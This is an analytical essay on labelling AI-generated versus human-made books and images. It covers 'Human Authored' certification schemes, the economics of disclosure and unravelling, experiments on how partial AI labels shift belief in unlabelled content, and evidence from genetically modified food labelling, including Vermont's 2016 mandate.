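### Certifying whole websites

Torrance and Tomlinson propose a graded, organic-style certification that would cover whole websites instead of single works. A site's owner would present verifiable evidence of where the site's content came from. The certifier could be a private body, like those that certify timber and seafood, or could work under federal oversight, possibly by the Department of Commerce. Their legal framework draws on trademark, unfair-advertising and competition law.

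Grades would let an honest site disclose some AI content, whereas a plain "no AI" mark would exclude it. But the comparison with organic food is difficult to sustain, because a wheat field changes slowly enough for annual inspections to be useful, while a news site may publish hundreds of articles a day. The certifier would have to keep sampling pages or monitor the software that staff write with. Winston AI, a detection company, already certifies sites after an audit that takes "just a few minutes" (*How can I get a HUMN-1 certification for my website or blog?*), which is little evidence about next month's articles. A voluntary scheme would also attract few applicants for its lowest grade.

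### Objections to the schemes, and their replies

Amna Khan, a consumer researcher at Manchester Metropolitan University, told the BBC that competing definitions of "human-made" are confusing consumers. Even the three programmes called "Human Authored" use different definitions, and the American one has changed. The Authors Guild's launch announcement, *AG Launches Human Authored Certification to Preserve Authenticity in Literature*, allowed AI for research or brainstorming. Later terms also allowed outlining, and authors complained, as the Guild acknowledges in *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. The Guild now accepts AI brainstorming and outlining only "at a very high level" and considers AI-developed characters and plots outside the spirit of the mark. The Canadian programme allows brainstorming and outlining as long as the AI generates no text. A novelist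 who took a detailed plot from a chatbot and wrote every sentence herself therefore seems to qualify in Canada, but her book would fall outside the spirit of the American rules.

The Guild replies that it regularly reviews its criteria as the technology changes, and the British Society of Authors hopes that more countries will join. So far the shared name has spread faster than a common rule for using it. Austrian publishers called a blanket "AI-free" label unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure, while Belgian publishers are considering a mark, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026).

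The second objection is that a scheme can't certify claims it doesn't check. Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) argues that labels on music need independent certification, and Friedman says much the same about books. She worries less about scammers than about legitimate authors who aren't honest about their AI use, or who think their use is acceptable. After talking to small presses that run manuscripts through Pangram, she guesses that 25–50% of non-fiction works now contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. Her guess doesn't show how many of those authors would sign a false declaration.

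Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, answered that most authors are honest and that few would risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a voluntary seal. The Guild adds that publishers already rely on authors' signed promises that their work is original. An organiser of the Canadian programme makes a more modest case in The Book (and Bird) Room's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), saying that the declaration is "not about proof" but a promise to the reader.

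The legal threat is real, but how much it deters lying depends on the chance of getting caught. If a false declaration could cost an author $200,000 and one liar in a thousand were caught, the expected cost would be $200. A publisher also knows its author and can withhold payment, while a reader knows only that somebody signed. A signed declaration is probably worth most from authors with long careers to protect, but readers already had the least reason to doubt those authors.

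A drawback of stronger checks is that detectors also flag honest people's work as AI-generated. The Reuters Institute reports that some writers are adding typos on purpose to seem human. Rasenberger says the Guild may adopt a detector once it finds one that won't mistake human writing for AI, but it would probably have to raise its fees.

The third objection is that certification favours established makers. The Guild's fee of $10 a title is a minor obstacle, although members pay nothing and publishers get quantity discounts. Rasenberger says the identity check alone costs about $2 a person, that the fee discourages scammers and that the Guild doesn't expect to break even. Membership is a more serious barrier. The British and Canadian programmes accept only members, so a newcomer who hasn't joined can't use the mark even if she wrote her book herself. The Society of Authors hopes to admit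 non-members eventually. Audits of drafts and sketches would be fairer in that they don't depend on reputation, but a beginner would have to pay for many hours of an auditor's time.

### Works that make no claim

None of these schemes gives buyers information about works outside them. One author quoted by Friedman asked whether customers in a shop where some books carry the Guild's mark would conclude that AI wrote all the others.

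A book may lack the mark because it contains AI text, or because its author has never heard of the scheme, objects to proving she is human or belongs to the wrong organisation. It may also be too old. The British and Canadian programmes register only titles published since 2020, which excludes novels from before language models could write one, even though readers can be surest that a person wrote those.

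## What people infer when there is no label

The author who asked whether customers would assume AI wrote every unmarked book was raising a well-known argument in economics. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why buyers should treat a seller's silence as a sign of low quality, and why good sellers, expecting this, will disclose their quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains the argument and why it often fails. If the argument held for books and pictures, a labelling mandate would be unnecessary, because human makers would identify themselves and buyers could safely assume that AI made everything else.

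### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose four novels go on sale. Readers would pay $10 for one with no AI text, $8 for one with a little, $6 for one with a lot and $4 for one written entirely by a chatbot. If readers can't tell them apart, they will pay the average, $7. The author of the all-human novel can get $10 by proving how she wrote it. Once she has, readers will pay only $6 for each of the others, so the author who used a little AI can get $8 by proving that it was only a little. The price of the last two then falls to $5, and the author who used a lot of AI can get $6 by disclosing that. Readers can then infer that the one novel without a disclosure was written entirely by a chatbot. Economists call this unravelling.

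Now suppose that proof costs $2.50 a copy. The all-human author still discloses, because she keeps $7.50. The author who used a little AI would keep only $5.50 if he disclosed, less than the $6 he gets otherwise, so he stays silent and the process stops. Readers face three undisclosed novels that differ a great deal. Dranove and Jin cite the general result that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose.

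The argument also assumes that buyers can verify a disclosure, but a dishonest author can sign a declaration as easily as an honest one. Dranove and Jin list eight conditions, including free disclosure, and most of them do not hold for human-made claims.

| Condition | Books and pictures |
|---|---|
| Quality varies along one clear dimension | A human-written novel can have AI pictures |
| Sellers know their own quality and buyers don't | Publishers don't always know how their artists work |
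| Disclosure is free | Marks involve fees, paperwork or audits |
| Sellers don't react strategically to one another | Roughly true of novels, which have thousands of sellers |
| Buyers will pay at least a little for any improvement | Some readers don't mind AI text |
| Buyers all want the same thing | Tastes differ by reader and by type of work |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Many don't |
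| Everyone knows how quality varies across the market | Estimates of the AI share depend on imperfect detectors |

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people draw the right conclusion from silence. In the experiment's game, one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then had to act. Players revealed good news but withheld bad news, so disclosure was less complete than theory predicts. Without repeated feedback, many of the second players weren't sceptical enough about silence. The players who withheld information predicted this trust accurately, on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on their predictions.

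Feedback is less likely to correct people's assumptions about unlabelled AI work. A diner who overestimates a restaurant may find out that evening, but someone who wrongly assumes that a person wrote an unlabelled novel may never find out, so experience won't correct the assumption. According to Dranove and Jin, even restaurants have usually kept their hygiene reports private until regulations forced them to disclose them.

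Silence can also make sense when audiences differ in taste. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses non-disclosure by firms that are unsure what their audience prefers. A studio that used AI to draw a game's backgrounds may be in that position if some players would resent it and others would be impressed. But few readers would object to a novel because a person wrote it, so uncertainty about taste explains the silence of AI users better than that of human authors.

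Human authors who don't certify their work can be worse off when others do. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim analyse goods whose quality buyers can't check and find that certifying some good products lowers the average quality of the uncertified rest, which can push other good producers out of the market. So a novelist who can't join a certification scheme could do worse once it starts, even though nobody has said anything false about her book.

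A mandate avoids this problem by requiring AI users to label their work, but it can also discourage companies from finding out whether AI was used. Dranove and Jin describe models in which sellers who must disclose whatever they know choose to know less. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. Similarly, if the law punished only knowing failures to label, a publisher would have a reason not to ask its illustrators whether they used AI.

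### How much doubt silence deserves

Since unravelling is incomplete, buyers need to know how much to doubt an item with no label or claim. Let *p* be the share of items that are AI, *m* the missed-label rate, *l* the false-claim rate and *h* the share of human items that carry a human-made claim. We assume for now that nobody puts an AI label on human work.

Under a mandate, the unlabelled items are the AI items that escaped the label, which make up a share *pm* of the market, and all the human items, which make up 1 − *p*. The chance that an unlabelled item is AI is therefore:

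*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

Under a claims-only regime, false claims make up a share *pl* of the market and honest ones make up (1 − *p*)*h*. The chance that an item with a human-made claim is AI is:

*pl* / (*pl* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

Suppose a market has 1,000 items, half of them AI-made, and a labeling mandate misses 10% of the AI items. Under policed "human-made" claims, 2% of AI items carry a false claim and 20% of human items carry an honest one. These rates are invented, but an AI share of one half is realistic for new books. Dibia cites research finding that titles containing AI text made up more than half of releases in 2025.

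| | Mandate: no label | Claims-only: human-made claim | Claims-only: no claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of items are AI | 50 AI, 500 human | 10 AI, 100 human | 490 AI, 400 human |
| Chance of AI | 9% | 9% | 55% |
| Nine in ten items are AI | 90 AI, 100 human | 18 AI, 20 human | 882 AI, 80 human |
| Chance of AI | 47% | 47% | 92% |

The two designs give equally reliable signals whenever *m* = *l*/*h*, where *m* is the missed-label rate, *l* is the false-claim rate and *h* is the share of honest makers who claim. This holds whatever the AI share, *p*. Among unlabelled items under the mandate, the ratio of AI to human work is *m* × *p*/(1 − *p*). Among items with a claim, it is (*l*/*h*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). For example, a false-claim rate of 2% produces the same doubt as a missed-label rate of 10% if only one honest maker in five claims.

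The designs differ in how much human work buyers can find. When half the market is AI, a reader who sticks to unlabelled books under the mandate can choose from all 500 human ones, while a reader who sticks to claimed books can choose from only 100. The other 400 human books are mixed in with 490 AI books, so the absence of a claim raises the chance that a book is AI only from 50% to 55%. Most honest makers would have to use the claim before its absence became the bad news that Grossman and Milgrom described. If 90% of human books carried a claim, a book without one would have a 91% chance of being AI.

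Both signals become less reliable as AI work becomes more common, even if the rate of cheating stays the same. With nine AI items for every human one, almost half of the items that appear human-made are AI. Bringing that share back to 9% would require cutting the missed-label rate from 10% to about 1% under a mandate, or the false-claim rate from 2% to about 0.2% under a claims-only regime. Enforcement that is good enough today could therefore be too weak in a few years.

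These figures also assume that the mandate covers everything. Suppose instead that half the market is AI but the law requires labels on only 30% of AI items, roughly in the spirit of the EU's visible-label rules. In a market of 1,000 items, 350 of the 500 AI items fall outside the law and another 15 lack a required label. An unlabelled item then has a 42% chance of being AI, although the missed-label rate is still 10%.

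Mistaken AI labels on human work would change the calculation less. If 5% of human items carried one, the chance that an unlabelled item was AI would rise only from 9.1% to 9.5%. The mistakes would mainly harm the makers of the 25 mislabelled works.

### Experiments with partly labelled feeds

People don't judge pictures with these formulas in mind, so the practical question is whether labelling some pictures changes what they believe about the others. When labels make people more likely to believe that unlabelled items are authentic, researchers call this the implied authenticity effect.

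*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 877 German Instagram users saw twelve posts, mostly about politics. Six had real news photographs and six had images made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. The others saw either "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on three of the AI images, chosen at random. For each post, participants rated whether the event shown had really happened.

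The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the labelled images by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by about the same amount. Seeing labels also raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth the size of the drop from the "AI-generated" label. That is a rise of 0.019 on a scale from 0 ("definitely not authentic") to 1 ("definitely authentic").

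Much of this rise may reflect sound reasoning rather than a harmful side effect. Six of the twelve posts were authentic, so once three AI images were labelled, six of the nine unlabelled posts were authentic. A participant who knew the mix and had nothing else to go on should have raised her estimate of the chance that an unlabelled post was authentic from 50% to 67%, far more than people did. The comparison is rough because participants didn't know the mix and could also judge each picture by its content, but it suggests that they hardly treated a missing label as a guarantee of authenticity.

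Belief in the real photographs rose by 0.024, a statistically significant change that moved people closer to the truth. Belief in the unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which was not significant. The difference between the two increases wasn't significant either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to settle the matter. They also labelled half of the AI images in both groups, so the experiment can't show whether people would be more cautious if a platform failed to label nine in ten AI images. If people weren't more cautious, the same small rise in belief in unlabelled AI images would be much harder to defend.

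Other studies disagree about whether the effect exists. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 respondents evaluated political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, studied unlabelled AI images that people saw after labelled ones and found a total effect close to zero. They attribute this to two opposing reactions. The earlier labels made later unlabelled images seem more likely to be human work, but also made people more suspicious of images in general.

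The findings conflict less than they seem to. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect for unlabelled AI images, and Pawelczyk and colleagues found no significant one. The clearest rise in the German experiment was for real photographs, which is welcome. But the German sample was young and confident online. Only four of the 877 participants were 65 or older, so the experiment provides little evidence about the people whom a missing label might mislead most.

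### When "not AI" turns into "true"

A more serious mistake is to conclude that a post's claim is true because the post has no AI label. This resembles the implied truth effect, which Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 when they put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the warnings in the first experiment lowered belief in the flagged headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, while belief in the unflagged ones rose by 0.011. Those readers could at least suppose that a fact-checker had looked at the unflagged headlines, whereas nobody checks a caption before leaving an AI label off a genuine photograph.

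In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Each post paired an AI or human-made image with a true or false claim, and there were six posts of each kind. One group saw no labels and another saw a correct label on every AI image. In the last group, a third of the AI images lacked a label and a third of the human-made images wrongly had one.

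Labels helped people reject false claims beside AI images, raising accuracy on those posts from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images, such as real photographs used out of context. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

That result isn't a rational response to a labelling system, even one that labels every AI image. A reader who sees no label may reasonably become more confident that a camera took the picture, but a photograph of last year's flood doesn't show that this year's flood happened. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may treat AI labels as misinformation warnings, or may focus so hard on spotting AI that they forget about older kinds of deception.

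Errors in the labels made people more likely to believe claims beside AI images, whether the claims were true or false. People kept relying on the labels even though the system was wrong a third of the time. Yet most participants who answered questions about labels afterwards agreed that users would lose trust if they learned of even occasional mistakes. The danger for a mandate is that few users will learn of them, because users can't see that a label is missing.

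*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that the implied truth effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. A government campaign to teach people what a missing label means might therefore not work.

### Unlabelled strawberries

*Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand* (Yeh, Gómez and Kaiser, 2019) directly compares how presence labels and absence claims affect demand for unlabelled food. The researchers asked 1,306 Americans whether they would buy strawberries, apples and potatoes at ordinary market prices. Each person saw the produce in turn under two of three conditions: unlabelled, "Genetically Modified" or "Not Genetically Modified". The researchers varied the order and compared people who saw unlabelled produce first with people who saw it after a label.

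| Produce | Share willing to buy |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled, seen first | 65.2% |
| Unlabelled, seen after "Genetically Modified" | 77.7% |
| Unlabelled, seen after "Not Genetically Modified" | 67.2% |
| "Not Genetically Modified", seen first | 78.7% |
| "Genetically Modified", seen first | 41.5% |

After seeing produce labelled "Genetically Modified", people were almost as willing to buy unlabelled produce as produce labelled "not GM". Yeh and colleagues conclude that mandatory GM labels could make "not GM" labels on fresh produce unnecessary. If AI labels worked the same way, human authors would get much of the benefit of a "human-made" badge without applying for one.

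The "not GM" label did no detectable harm to unlabelled produce, which is reassuring for authors who fear that other people's badges will make their own books look worse. But Yeh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the label "rBST-free", meaning that farmers hadn't treated the cows with a synthetic growth hormone, reduced demand for ordinary milk. They suggest the results differ because shoppers had seen "not GM" labels for years and no longer inferred anything from them about other food. "Human-made" badges are new, so at first they may work more like the milk label and reduce demand for books without one.

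The effects would probably be smaller in a real shop. Participants spent no money, and they saw the labels in sequence, so ordinary strawberries may have looked good only because the previous ones had looked bad. Yeh and colleagues call their estimates upper bounds, partly because American law uses the less familiar word "bioengineered". They also point out that most fresh produce isn't genetically modified. Some participants who had hesitated over unlabelled strawberries were therefore worrying about something unlikely, and demand may have risen because their beliefs became more accurate.

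### Suspicion where nothing carries a label

People can still be suspicious when nothing is labelled, and their suspicion depends partly on whether they think human and AI work are mixed together. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, participants read Airbnb hosts' profiles. People had written all the profiles, but the researchers presented some as AI-written. Trust in those profiles fell only if participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI writing, which the researchers called the Replicant Effect. As AI work spreads, most markets become mixtures of this kind, and neither mandatory AI labels nor policed "human-made" claims can hide that. A "human-made" badge may even remind shoppers that some of the other books aren't human-made.

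Dibia argues that Amazon is such a mixed market. Critical reviews there raised suspicions of AI authorship in all eight categories that Dibia examined, including gardening (5.7%), not just in books about generative AI. Some suspicions looked well founded, as when several reviewers of the same book independently pointed to pasted chatbot responses. Star ratings can conceal the problem. The book that drew the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship.

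These reviews can't show how many suspicions were correct, because nobody established which books contained AI text. Dibia deliberately collected low-rated reviews, mostly ones that other customers had found helpful, so the figures overstate how often ordinary readers complain about AI. The reviews do show what readers treat as evidence when they aren't told whether a book contains AI text. Judged that way, a human author with a dull style and no public profile could easily be suspected of using AI.

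People are suspicious of news photographs too. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California. Some saw it with its original news agency photograph, and others with a close AI imitation.

| Image | Share who said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% |
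| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% |

Participants' answers about genuine news photographs were so close to 50% that they look more like guessing than conviction. Participants had to answer yes or no even if they were unsure, and the question itself raised the possibility of AI, so the result does not show that almost half of Britons disbelieve such photographs. The captions helped little, which is more worrying. Only about half of the people who saw an AI image with a plain label underneath could say afterwards that it was AI. People who overlook a label will hardly notice when one is missing. An agency credit, which works much like a claim of authenticity, reduced mistaken suspicion by only about four percentage points.

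Mistaken suspicion could hurt honest outlets. People who thought the image was AI were about 10 percentage points less likely to request the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but these beliefs were not randomly assigned, and people who already disliked the article may have been more likely to call its picture fake. *Beauty Is Human* raises the same difficulty about art. When Adena and colleagues looked only at changes in belief caused by their randomly assigned labels, they still found lower ratings of the outlet's quality, but their estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to be informative.

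### Adding a positive tag

Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and, to counter the implied truth effect, put "verified" tags on some others. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the tags removed the unearned rise in belief in unlabeled headlines. When readers saw both kinds of label, they could assume that nobody had checked an unlabeled headline.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing "human-made" labels alongside AI labels in the same way, which would combine a mandate with policed claims. Whether people would learn more from the combination depends on the error rates. Suppose half of 1,000 items are AI, a broad mandate misses 10% of them, and the earlier rates of false and honest claims apply. If everyone who makes a false claim also skips the AI label, 110 items carry a human-made claim, and 10 of those claims are false. Another 440 items have neither a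 claim nor an AI label, and 40 of them are AI. Both groups are 9% AI, so a buyer who knows about the mandate learns nothing more from the claim.

"Human-made" claims add information only if *l*/*h* is lower than *m*. If audits cut the false claims from ten to one, about 1% of the items with a claim would be AI, compared with 11% of the items with neither a label nor a claim. Buyers would have good reason to look for the claim, and makers who didn't use it would lose only a little of the trust they had gained from the mandate.

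Experience with "verified" tags suggests that people might stop drawing any conclusion from the absence of both labels. Under the narrow mandate, that would be a clear improvement, because 47% of unlabelled items would be AI. Under the broad mandate, people would stop assuming that unlabelled work is human-made, though they would have been right about nine times out of ten, and 400 human works whose makers hadn't asked for a badge would lose that presumption.

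## Whether labels stigmatised genetically modified food

A label that makes unlabelled work more believable may also put people off the labelled work. A reader who skips a novel labelled "AI-generated" may already have preferred novels written by humans. Or she may have had no such preference and think, because of the label alone, that something must be wrong with the book. Economists call this second reaction stigma, an aversion that the label creates and that nothing she knows about the book supports.

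Researchers have looked for stigma most thoroughly in labels on genetically modified (GM) food. The most common fear, that GM food is unhealthy, has little scientific support. The US National Academies reviewed over 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that eating GM crops harms health (Thomas, Fan and Stevens, 2020, *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling*). Yet 49% of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2018 that GM ingredients make food worse for you. A label that deepened this fear would reduce informed trust. But some people avoid GM food for other reasons, such as seed patents or religious belief, and a label that helps them do so doesn't stigmatise the food.

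### Warning or reassurance

The stigma hypothesis is that people read a compulsory label as an official warning, because governments usually have a reason for requiring one. In *Might consumers interpret GMO labels as a warning label?*, the economist Jayson Lusk quotes Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama. Sunstein argued that a mandate would lead many consumers to suspect that officials and scientists "believe that something is wrong with GM foods". If he is right, much of the harm comes from the label being compulsory, and the same words would do less harm if a company chose to print them.

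The rival view is that disclosure lowers fear. People tend to worry less about risks they can control, so shoppers who can use a label to avoid GM corn may stop worrying about it. They may also trust a company more if it tells them what is in its food. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, set out both possibilities and note that earlier evidence was mixed.

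### Apples, cereal boxes and auctions

Costanigro and Lusk (2014), in *The signaling effect of mandatory labels on genetically engineered food*, tested whether merely seeing a GM label makes people more worried about GM food. In one study, people chose between apples. Some saw "contains" labels, some saw "does not contain" labels, and a control group saw labels about ripening with ethylene instead. In the other, people looked at a box of Cheerios with or without the small print "partially produced with genetic engineering". Everyone then answered questions about how safe GM food was and how much it concerned them.

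Neither study found a consistent difference in concern. However, each group had only about 200 people, so the researchers would probably have missed an effect as small as the 0.14 standard deviations that Wittenberg and colleagues found for an "AI-Generated" label. The researchers also point out that a survey can't imitate a government, so it can't fully test the idea that compulsion is what alarms people.

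The choices between apples looked more like evidence of stigma. People would pay more than twice as much to avoid GM apples under "contains" labels as under "does not contain" labels. But part of that gap could arise even if people disliked GM apples equally under both labels. Suppose a shopper would pay 40 cents to avoid an apple that is certainly GM. Under complete "contains" labelling, she'd pay 40 cents extra for an unlabelled apple, because she knows it isn't GM. Under "does not contain" labelling, if she thinks 40% of unlabelled apples are GM, she'd pay only 16 cents extra for a labelled one. Lusk mentions such beliefs about unlabelled apples as one possible explanation.

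Ethylene is a natural plant hormone that ripens fruit, and it had caused no significant public controversy. Yet people would pay about as much to avoid ethylene-ripened apples as GM ones. Few of them can have had a settled opinion about ethylene, so it seems that naming an unfamiliar process on a label was enough to make them avoid it.

Liaukonyte, Streletskaya and colleagues (2013), in *Consumer Response to 'Contains' and 'Free of' Labeling*, tested labels for several disputed ingredients and processes in a laboratory experiment with 351 adults. A "contains" label lowered what people would pay, while a "free of" label made a difference only when people also read negative information about the ingredient. This makes sense, because "free of X" means little to someone who has no reason to avoid X. Surprisingly, the negative information weakened the effect of the "contains" label.

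A later experiment, reported in *Noisy Information Signals and Endogenous Preferences for Labeled Attributes* (Liaukonyte, Streletskaya and Kaiser, 2015), suggests why. The researchers gave 169 adults $25 each and let them bid on seven foods, including a granola bar with GM ingredients and gummy bears with an artificial colour. They then picked one food and a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the food at that price. It made sense for people to bid what each food was worth to them, because their bid affected whether they bought it but not how much they paid.

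| Average bid | Mostly organic shoppers | Conventional shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| No label | $0.86 | $0.84 |
| "Contains" label | $0.36 | $0.80 |
| "Contains" label plus critics' claims | $0.47 | $0.58 |

Liaukonyte and colleagues argue that organic shoppers took the bare label as a vague warning and, not knowing exactly what was wrong with the food, imagined something worse than the critics claimed. That would be stigma, but the evidence for it is weak. Organic shoppers already avoid many of these ingredients, so the drop from 86 to 36 cents may just reflect their existing preferences. Only the recovery to 47 cents suggests that the label had exaggerated the risk, and it could be due to chance, since only 20 organic shoppers saw the label alone.

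Conventional shoppers hardly reacted to the label alone. Their bids fell sharply only when they read the critics' claims, so for people without strong views, arguments about an ingredient lowered bids more than naming it on the packet did.

Kim, Kim and Arora's *The Impact of GMO Labeling on Consumer Choices* summarises four studies that come closer to comparing a mandate with policed claims. Both "contains GMO" and "non-GMO" labels reduced the share of people choosing GM products, and "contains" labels reduced it more. They also made people less attentive to price and more reluctant to buy anything in the category. People preferred non-GM products most strongly when both labels were on display.

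The design of the label mattered too. People who saw a positive GM label, such as a green logo that looked like an endorsement, were less negative about GM food than people who saw a neutral one. The effect was larger among those with no strong opinion. A government worried about stigma can therefore try to reduce it by changing the label's design, without dropping the label. Brazil's label, by contrast, is a yellow triangle that resembles a caution sign.

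Not every experiment finds that labels change choices. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* reports that students' choices stayed the same despite their negative attitudes to GM food.

### Vermont's month of compulsory labels

Vermont is the only US state that has put its own GM labelling mandate into effect. From 1 July 2016, its Act 120 required the words "produced with genetic engineering", or a similar notice, on packaged food with more than 0.9% GM ingredients by weight. Manufacturers risked fines of $1,000 a day for each product. On 29 July President Obama signed a law that replaced Act 120 with a national standard for "bioengineered" food.

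The mandate therefore lasted four weeks and was weak even then. Thomas and colleagues explain that shops had six months to sell food packaged before July, and manufacturers had a year before anyone could sue them. Some companies stopped shipping products to Vermont. Others had announced labels for the whole country months earlier, starting with Campbell's in January 2016. Labels stayed on many packets long after the law ended. This makes Vermont a better test of GM labels that appear during a public argument than of a settled mandate.

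### Did the labels reassure Vermonters?

Kolodinsky and Lusk report that the labels reduced opposition to GM food by 19%. They used 7,871 survey answers, collected before and after the labels appeared, to compare the change in Vermont with the change in the rest of the country. Answers ran from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more opposition or concern.

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Gap |
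|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| *Labels required, July 2016* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Opposition in Vermont fell between March and November 2016 by more than sampling error alone could explain. But about half of that fall had reversed by March 2017, when the gap between Vermont and the rest of the country was almost exactly what it had been in March 2014. How much the labels seem to have reassured people depends mainly on whether the comparison starts from the peak in March 2016 or from the calmer years before it.

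The 19% figure also depends on the model. A simple comparison of the averages before and after gives a fall of 0.28 points, and adjusting for demographics gives 0.26. The estimate rises to 0.59 when the model includes separate trends for Vermont and the rest of the country. Opposition in Vermont was rising before the labels and rose again between the two later surveys, so this model assumes that it would have kept rising without them, which is a lot to infer from five surveys.

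Kolodinsky and Lusk then divide 0.594 by 3.077, the model's prediction for Vermont after labelling, which gives 19%. A percentage fall is normally calculated from the earlier, higher value, which would give 16%. On the simplest model it would be about 7%. These percentages describe movement along a scale on which 1 means strong support, not a fall in the number of opponents.

The two samples also answered different questions. Interviewers phoned Vermonters and asked whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply. Respondents to the national survey said online how concerned they were that GM food would be a health hazard in what they ate over the next two weeks. Comparing changes removes any constant difference between the questions, but news can affect the answers differently. For example, a Vermonter who changed her mind about the environmental effects of GM crops might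 answer the question about support differently, but a question about health hazards wouldn't detect that change.

Even so, the surveys are evidence against the stronger versions of the stigma hypothesis. If mandatory labels had frightened many Vermonters, opposition should have been higher afterwards, and it wasn't. The evidence that labels permanently reassure people is much weaker.

The labels may have caused little alarm partly because most people never noticed them. Kolodinsky, Morris and Pazuniak (2018), in *How consumers use mandatory genetic engineering (GE) labels*, analysed answers from 942 Vermonters, nearly a third of whom reported seeing one. About half of those who had seen a label used it to act on an opinion they already held. For 13% of those who had seen one, or 4% of the whole sample, the label influenced what they wanted as well as what they bought. People aren't always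 good at explaining why they changed their minds, so 4% may be too low. But if it is roughly right, the label gave people information far more often than it stigmatised the food.

### What Vermonters bought

Supermarket sales are a tougher test than opinions. Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues (2023), in *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects*, found that adding Vermont's mandatory GMO labels to a market that already had voluntary non-GMO labels had no effect on demand. The debate over the law did affect demand, raising sales of non-GMO products before any mandatory label appeared.

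An earlier version of the study, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (2021), describes the method in detail. The researchers used checkout data on breakfast cereals and identified the non-GMO ones from the register of the Non-GMO Project, a non-profit certifier. They compared Vermont with a weighted mix of counties in Maine where cereal sales had followed a similar trend. Maine had also passed a labelling law, but it couldn't take effect until other states acted.

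Vermont's House of Representatives passed its labelling bill in May 2013. Over the next three years, the non-GMO share of cereal sales rose by 1.6 percentage points more in Vermont than in the Maine comparison. That is a large change, since non-GMO cereals averaged only about 4% of sales in the states debating labels. During this period, campaigners held local events in Vermont and the state sought public comment on its draft rules. When the mandate took effect in July 2016, researchers detected no further change for either GM or non-GMO cereals.

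Adalja and colleagues tested whether publicity had the same effect elsewhere by following 55 new non-GMO cereals in 9,590 shops nationwide. The cereals sold better where and when more people searched Google for "GMO", and searches peaked during fights over labelling laws. Searches a year later didn't predict sales, and prices and the number of new products didn't track searches. In the published version, differences in awareness tied to legislation statistically account for 36% of the uptake of new non-GMO products. However, people who already disliked GM food may have both searched more and bought more, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of publicity.

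A second study of shop data had different findings about the labels. Penn State's *Mandatory labeling on genetically engineered foods may reduce customer purchases* describes research by Linlin Fan, Andrew Stevens and Betty Thomas, who compared Vermont with Oregon and Washington. While the law was in force, sales of labelled canned soup fell by 5.9%, while sales of non-GMO products rose by 2.5% and organic products by 1.7%. Penn State reports that sales of the labelled products rose by 6% after the law ended.

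Fan suggests that people may have become more comfortable with GM food, but publicity is at least as good an explanation. Campbell's had chosen to label its soup nationwide, so repeal gave it no reason to remove the words from its cans in August. But a month of rallies and news coverage had ended, during which Vermonters' searches for "GMO" had peaked. In the earlier version of the soup study, Thomas and colleagues say their estimate includes the effect of greater awareness in Vermont.

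In the 2020 version, the evidence that sales began to recover also depends on adjusting for soup prices, which rose in Vermont relative to the other two states. Without the adjustment, sales were down about 9% in July and 13% in the six weeks after repeal.

The two teams also disagree about the years before the labels. Thomas and colleagues found that after Vermont's governor signed the law, sales of non-GMO products there fell by 3.5% relative to Oregon and Washington. But those states held referendums on GM labels in 2013 and 2014. If campaigns raise non-GMO sales, as Adalja and colleagues found, they would have raised sales in Oregon and Washington too, making Vermont's sales look weaker by comparison.

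### Why the experiments and the shops disagree

Adalja and colleagues note that people in earlier studies were willing to pay, on average, over 40% more for non-GMO food. Most of those studies used surveys or laboratory experiments, and people often don't pay what they say they would. This gap can't fully explain the high figure, however, because Liaukonyte and colleagues found large effects when people bid their own money.

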